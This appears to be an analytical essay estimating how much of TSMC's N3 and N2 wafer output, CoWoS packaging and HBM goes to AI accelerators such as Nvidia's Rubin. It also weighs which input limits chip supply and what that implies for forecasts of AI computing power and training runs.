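Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four companies used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, about 87% of CoWoS capacity and about 10% of advanced logic wafers, up from 7.1% in 2024. Nvidia alone accounted for 69.3% of the HBM, 58.5% of the CoWoS capacity and 7.4% of the logic wafers in 2025.

A separate summary by Epoch AI gives slightly different results: more than 90% for both memory and packaging, and about 12% for logic. Most of the difference in logic probably comes from the lag. In the summary, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 16 weeks, so it compares 2025 chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when output was lower. The summary's total is 3.2–3.5 million wafers, while the quarterly figures in the *Methodology* add up to 3.8 million for calendar 2025. Accelerator wafers that make up 10% of the larger total would make up about 11%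 of the smaller one.

Neither percentage shows how much of N3 went to AI, because both combine N3 with N5 and leave out the CPUs and network switches in AI systems. Most accelerators still used N5 in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four companies' accelerators combined.

### How many Rubin GPUs fit on a wafer

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes Nvidia's Rubin, a current accelerator, as two 3-nanometre compute dies of the largest printable size, with smaller chiplets for input and output. The lithography limit is 26 by 33 mm, so each compute die covers 858 square millimetres.

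A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

In this formula, d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If 3 mm is lost at the rim, as Epoch AI assumes, d is 294 mm and the formula gives 79 − 22 = 57 dies. This is an approximation, and a grid of 26 by 33 mm rectangles can fit up to 64. A round figure of 60 dies, between the two, gives 30 Rubins per defect-free wafer.

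Defects lower that number considerably. If they fall at random, the yield, or share of dies without any defects, is e^(−SD), where S is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced nodes at 50–85%, with large dies near the low end. For a die of 858 square millimetres, a 50% yield implies about 0.08 defects per square centimetre and an 85% yield about 0.02. At the higher defect rate, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres would have a yield of 92%.

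Designers can save some of the dies that have defects. Nvidia prints 91 cores on the compute die of its Vera CPU but uses only 88, as Chu and colleagues note, so a defect in one core doesn't necessarily make the die unusable. The share of dies that Nvidia can sell is therefore higher than the share without defects, but outsiders do not know by how much.

With a die yield of 50–85% and a packaging yield of 95%, a wafer supplies about 14–24 Rubins. The 95% figure is at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the simpler version of CoWoS, and the version used for designs like Blackwell's may have a lower yield.

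### Why SemiAnalysis gets fewer

Chiam and colleagues' scenario of moving a quarter of phone wafers to AI implies only about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPU v7s per wafer. At 14–24 Rubins per wafer, the same wafers would supply 1.6–2.6 million Rubins instead of their 0.7 million. Their smaller scenario moves 5% of phone wafers and yields 0.1 million Rubins or 0.3 million TPUs, but those figures are too heavily rounded to give a useful estimate of Rubins per wafer.

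Any explanation for this gap is an inference, but the most likely one is that the scenario counts all the N3 silicon that a Rubin system needs. According to Chu and colleagues, a rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink switch chips, or half a CPU and half a switch chip for each GPU. Vera's compute die is also the maximum size. If the switch die is about as large, each GPU needs three large dies instead of two, and a wafer supplies about 10–16 GPUs after losses. The smaller chiplets and the chips for optical links would lower that number further.

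A low assumed yield could explain more of the gap. With three large dies per GPU, the yield would have to be about 34% to bring the count down to 6.4. Rubin was still new when SemiAnalysis published the scenario in March 2026, so a cautious assumption would make sense, but 34% is well below Epoch AI's range.

Production time may explain the rest of the difference. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* puts production of a 5-nanometre wafer at about ten weeks, and N3 wafers probably take at least as long. Epoch AI allows another ten weeks between finished wafer and sale, so GPUs from a wafer that TSMC started after the middle of August would not be ready for sale in 2026. If the scenario counts only GPUs ready by the end of the year, it leaves out almost 40% of those made from the year's wafers. Three large dies per GPU, a yield of about 54% and this delay together give 6.4 Rubins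 per wafer. These assumptions are reasonable, but other combinations would give the same answer. The delay would also reduce the number of TPUs, so it doesn't explain why a wafer supplies more than twice as many TPUs as Rubins.

The right ratio depends on which wafers are counted. If an estimate of "AI wafers" includes those for CPUs and switches, multiplying it by 14–24 overstates the number of GPUs. The lower ratio suits such an estimate better, because the higher one applies only to wafers that TSMC uses for Rubin's compute dies.

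### Which errors matter most

The table compares the inputs needed to turn TSMC's N3 revenue into a number of Rubins. The last column shows the ratio of the highest number of Rubins to the lowest across each input's range, with the other inputs held fixed.

| Input | Range | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 50–85% | 1.7 times |
| Large N3 dies per Rubin, with or without CPU and switch | 2–3 | 1.5 times |
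| Average N3 wafer price | $17,000–22,000 | 1.3 times |
| Lag from wafer to sale, at mid-2026 growth | 10–16 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Large dies per wafer | 57–64 | 1.1 times |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | 1.04 times |
| Wafers as a share of TSMC's revenue | 84.5–85.4% | 1.01 times |

Yield has the largest effect and is hard to check, because neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes it for Rubin. The wafer price is easier to check. An assumed price is probably too low if it implies far more wafers than TSMC's fabs can make, as $20,000 does for the third quarter of 2026.

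Epoch AI's calculation starts from the number of accelerators, and uncertainty in that number can matter even more than uncertainty in the yield. The upper end of its interval for Google's TPUs in the first quarter of 2026 is 2.4 times the lower end. However, Nvidia used most of the wafers in the 2025 total, so an error of that size for Google would change the combined share by much less.

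## Which input limits output, and what that means for forecasts of computing power

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and a package, and its buyer needs a data centre with enough power to run it. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many accelerators come into use, and more of the others does not raise that number. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues argued that N3 wafers had become the main limit, after packaging and power had held back earlier stages of the AI build-out, and that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing.

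By one estimate, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting host CPUs and networking chips as well as accelerators. Phone and PC processors take most of the rest. Demand fills every N3 line in 2026, and in 2027 AI pushes out nearly all the other customers even though TSMC is adding capacity.

### Why the estimates of AI's share differ

Epoch AI came to a different conclusion about 2025. It identified packaging and memory as the main limits, because the four designers it studied used most of the world's CoWoS and HBM but only a small share of the logic wafers.

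Apart from the year, the biggest difference between the two estimates is that Epoch AI's logic share covers N5 as well as N3. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* add up to about 1.4 million N3 wafers and 2.4 million N5 wafers for 2025. Accelerators used about 10% of that total, or 380,000 wafers. If all of those had been N3 wafers, they would have made up 27% of N3 output. AI's share of N3 can therefore rise steeply just because designs move from N5 to N3.

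If TSMC ships about 2 million N3 wafers in 2026, AI's share comes to nearly 1.2 million, three times what the accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate used on both nodes in 2025. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a TSMC projection for AI wafer demand that works out to growth of 1.8 times a year. CPUs and switches explain some of the difference, and SemiAnalysis's Rubin figures suggest that it also assumes more wafers per accelerator.

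TSMC's revenue suggests that Epoch AI's count is too low. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue, or roughly $21–23 billion. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue. Even if all the packaging revenue came from accelerators, $8–11 billion would remain for their wafers. At Epoch AI's price of $18,500 for a 4-nanometre wafer, that would pay for 440,000–580,000 wafers. Some of these wafers went to designers that Epoch AI does not track.

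AI's true share of wafers in 2026 is probably somewhat below 60%. If so, more phone and PC wafers could be switched to AI chips, and the supply of AI chips could grow for longer before it depended on new fabs.

AI's share of an input is better evidence of how much AI's supply can still grow by taking from other users than of whether the input was scarce. An input can be scarce even when AI's share is low, since Nvidia could not have used Apple's wafers in 2025 if Apple had already contracted for them. Nor does a high share prove scarcity. Epoch AI finds almost no chance that the four designers used all of the CoWoS capacity that year, and the remainder includes other designers' chips and possibly idle capacity. Other users had almost no CoWoS capacity left for AI to take in 2025, and by the end of 2027 the same will be nearly true of N3.

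N3 also cannot limit every accelerator. For Blackwell, which still made up much of Nvidia's output in 2026, the relevant logic supply was N5.

### Packaging

TSMC contradicted the view that packaging was easing. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. He welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB, because customers could use it to package more TSMC wafers. His reason makes sense only if packaging was holding back at least some customers. Test equipment was also in short supply. In September, Chen still listed CoWoS as scarce alongside N3 and N2.

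Wafers and CoWoS packaging can be in short supply at the same time. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since spare packaging lines would earn nothing without dies. A small planning error in either direction therefore decides which input runs out first, and that input can differ between customers.

Epoch AI's benchmarks put CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026, up about 40%. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC plans to expand capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, its method for stacking dies, by more than 80% a year through 2027. If each package gets larger, the number of packages will grow more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers. TSMC now makes packages five times the size of the largest printable die and plans a version 14 times the size of that die for 2028.

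Packaging is still easier to expand than wafer supply because outside suppliers can do some of the packaging, but none of them can make a die designed for N3. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor can take some of the work, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200 GPUs meant for China. Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging technology to different degrees.

### Memory

HBM is the input most likely to replace logic wafers as the limit. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much as Rubin. If accelerator output rose 1.4 times and each chip carried 1.5 times as much memory, demand for HBM would rise 2.1 times. To meet that demand, memory makers would have to repeat their growth in 2025, one of their best years, when the HBM market roughly doubled in value from $18 billion to $35 billion.

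Memory makers can divert production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, and nearly four times as much with the newest generation, HBM4. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured by quantity of memory. Because HBM needs more wafers, the freed capacity would make only about 20–27% more HBM. Their main forecast is that shipments will fall by 10–15%, which memory makers had probably already planned for.

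Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to HBM in 2026, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts. Accelerator companies can offer higher prices in the contracts for 2027. That would increase HBM production and leave less ordinary DRAM for phones and servers, but the servers in AI data centres need ordinary DRAM too. Each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

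Memory supply depends partly on logic capacity. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that customers also use N3 for HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack. Some of the extra HBM will therefore need N3 wafers too.

### Data centres and power

Wei asked cloud companies about demand, and one told him that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He also looked into turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no shortage that worried him. According to 张's transcript, he said in October that the results of TSMC's own data-centre inspections were good.

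The inspections are better evidence than the conversations, because a customer who wants more chips has a reason to play down other obstacles. But the inspections covered only the United States, and TSMC has published no figures from them. A site that is ready for the chips arriving in 2026 may not have enough power for twice as many in 2028.

If power does become the limit, forecasters will need to count megawatts instead of wafers. N2 would then matter more for its efficiency than for its density. A chip that uses 25–30% less power for the same work lets an operator fit 33–43% more computing power into the same electricity supply, ignoring the power used by other equipment.

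### How to identify the limiting input

Stocks of unfinished and unsold products are the most direct evidence of which input limits output. If logic wafers are the limit, packaging lines will sit idle and HBM will go unused for lack of dies. If packaging is the limit, finished dies will pile up. If HBM is the limit, dies will also pile up, but packaging lines will have spare capacity. If data centres or power are the limit, finished accelerators will sit in warehouses while their buyers delay delivery.

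TSMC's published accounts are too coarse to show clearly which input limits output. The company held 74 days of inventory at the end of 2025, 87 in the middle of 2026 and 82 at the end of September. A packaging shortage could explain the rise, but so could the start of N2 production, which fills the fabs with unfinished wafers.

In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, which Epoch AI takes to be mostly HBM for the data-centre business, along with $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval, so the finished stock does not show a shortage of electricity.

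The rising GPU rental prices that Chiam and colleagues cite show that installed computing power is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise them. A better test would be whether accelerator shipments rise after one input suddenly becomes more plentiful. If TSMC's first new N3 fab opens in 2027 and shipments do not rise a few months later, something other than N3 wafers is the limit.

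Present evidence suggests that wafers and packaging both limited output in 2026, and that wafers are the more lasting problem. TSMC said in April that a new fab, once finished, takes another one to two years to reach full output. HBM could become the tighter limit in 2027 if memory per chip rises as planned.

### Growth from more wafers and from better chips

Where logic wafers are the limit, a simple identity gives the growth in computing power:

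growth in new computing power = growth in AI wafers × growth in performance per wafer

"New computing power" means the combined performance of the accelerators made in a year, not of all those already installed.

According to SemiAnalysis's figures, AI's share of N3 output rises from 60% to 86% in 2027. With no added capacity, that would multiply AI's N3 wafers by 1.43. If N3 output also grows from an average of 175,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 205,000 in 2027, which is plausible given the planned new fabs, AI's N3 wafers would grow by a factor of 1.68.

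AI's total wafer supply would grow less than its N3 supply, because Rubin chips made on N3 would partly replace Blackwell chips made on N5. If N5 made up a quarter of AI's wafers in 2026, and the number of N5 wafers halved in 2027, the total across both nodes would rise to only about 1.4 times its 2026 level. Higher performance per wafer on N3 would partly offset this slower growth.

Once AI uses 86% of N3 wafers, taking the remaining 14% would increase its wafer supply by only a factor of 1.16. Later growth in computing power has to come from new N3 fabs, N2 and better designs.

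TSMC's symposium chart showed N2 capacity growing 70% a year through 2028. The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) attributes the figure to TSMC executive Cliff Hou, who presented it in April, and TrendForce's May report applies it to N2 and A16 together. The reports all got the figure from TSMC, so their agreement confirms the plan but not that TSMC will achieve it. Growth of 70% a year would mean 2.9 times as much capacity in 2028 as in 2026. Wei's later forecast for 2027 is higher.

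A rough estimate for both nodes starts from 190,000 N3 wafers and 100,000 N2 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If N2 grows 70% a year, it would reach about 290,000 by the end of 2028. Three new N3 fabs, each making 25,000 wafers a month, would bring N3 to 265,000. The combined total would grow from 290,000 to 555,000 wafers a month, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

AI could grow faster than that by taking a larger share of N2. If phones and PCs use almost all N2 wafers at the end of 2026, AI will have only about 40% of the two nodes' combined wafers, even with 60% of N3. Phone makers that leave N3 for N2 may therefore have to compete with AI for wafers again a year or two later.

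Performance per wafer depends on both the process and the design. N2's gains in density and speed, multiplied together, give at most about 1.3 times the performance per wafer of N3E, and only if the operator accepts the higher power use. Designers can raise it further, for example by using number formats with fewer bits.

In October 2025, Wei used this factor to explain why the number of tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) was growing faster than TSMC's AI revenue. TrendForce reports his estimate that the number was almost doubling every three months, or growing nearly 16-fold a year. Newer nodes can explain only a small part of that growth, and most of it must have come from more efficient models, better software and fuller use of existing chips. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how many wafers AI needs.

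### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that production of AI chips would grow by a factor of 1.3–2 a year, with packaging and HBM as the main limits. TSMC's figure of 1.8 a year for accelerator wafers falls in the upper half of that range. This figure only partly tests the projection, because it starts in 2022 and measures wafer demand rather than chip production.

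Small differences in yearly growth lead to very large differences in chip output by 2030. Forecasters who applied Epoch AI's range in 2025 arrived at 7.4 million to 144 million chips for 2030. Six years of growth at 2 times a year gives 13 times as many chips as six years at 1.3 times, which accounts for most of the spread. The low end already looks unlikely, because growth would have to slow sharply while TSMC is building more fabs than ever. The high end would require AI chip output to double every year, well above the estimated 1.4 times for N3 and N2 capacity, so AI chips would have to keep taking wafers from other products until those products had few left.

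The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, uses nearly the same identity. It assumes that chip production grows by a factor of 1.65 a year and performance per chip by a factor of 1.35, and projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year through 2027. Its production figure looks reasonable but not cautious compared with the 2027 estimates above, which are 1.4 times for all AI wafers and 1.68 times for N3 alone.

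Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 economic model of AI automation, represents supply limits as adjustment costs. The faster companies try to expand their computing hardware, the less they get for each additional dollar. This matches some of what happened in 2026, when TSMC paid more for its tools and AI companies could get more wafers mainly by taking them from phones. But a smooth cost curve fits less well once AI has taken most of the wafers, because companies then can't get more N3 output at any price until the next fab opens.

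TSMC's own guidance has been too low.

| Forecast | Original figure | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue growth in 2026 | Close to 30% (January 2026) | About 44% (October 2026) |
| TSMC's AI accelerator revenue, yearly growth 2024–2029 | Mid-40s percent (October 2025) | Mid-to-high 50s (January 2026); "stronger" still, with no number (July) |
| N2 capacity, yearly growth 2026–2028 | 70% (April 2026) | "Bigger" (July); more than double in 2027 (October) |
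| AI's share of N3 in 2027 | 86% (SemiAnalysis, March 2026) | Not yet known |

The change in the accelerator guidance makes a large difference over five years, because growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4, while 57% multiplies it by 9.5. Neither figure is a forecast of computing power. Revenue grows faster than the number of wafers when wafers and packaging become more expensive, but revenue growth doesn't reflect most of the improvement in performance per wafer.

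### Total supply and the largest training run

A forecast of the world's chip supply does not directly give the size of the largest training run, because one developer can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. If the world's computing power doubles in a year and a developer's share rises from 10% to 15%, its computing power triples. A developer can also use more of its chips for a single run, or let the run last longer.

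*AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would hold 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that the computation used in training runs was growing about 4 times a year. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year, the remaining factor of 1.8 has to come from larger shares of that stock and longer runs. Over four years that factor compounds to about 10, so a developer that started with a tenth of the world's chips would need nearly all of them if its runs did not get longer.

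A wafer shortage can therefore slow the whole industry well before it slows the largest training run. The leading developers can outbid smaller ones or move chips from serving customers to training, but both cost them money. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more if it had had more computing power. A developer in that position gives up sales for every chip it moves to training.
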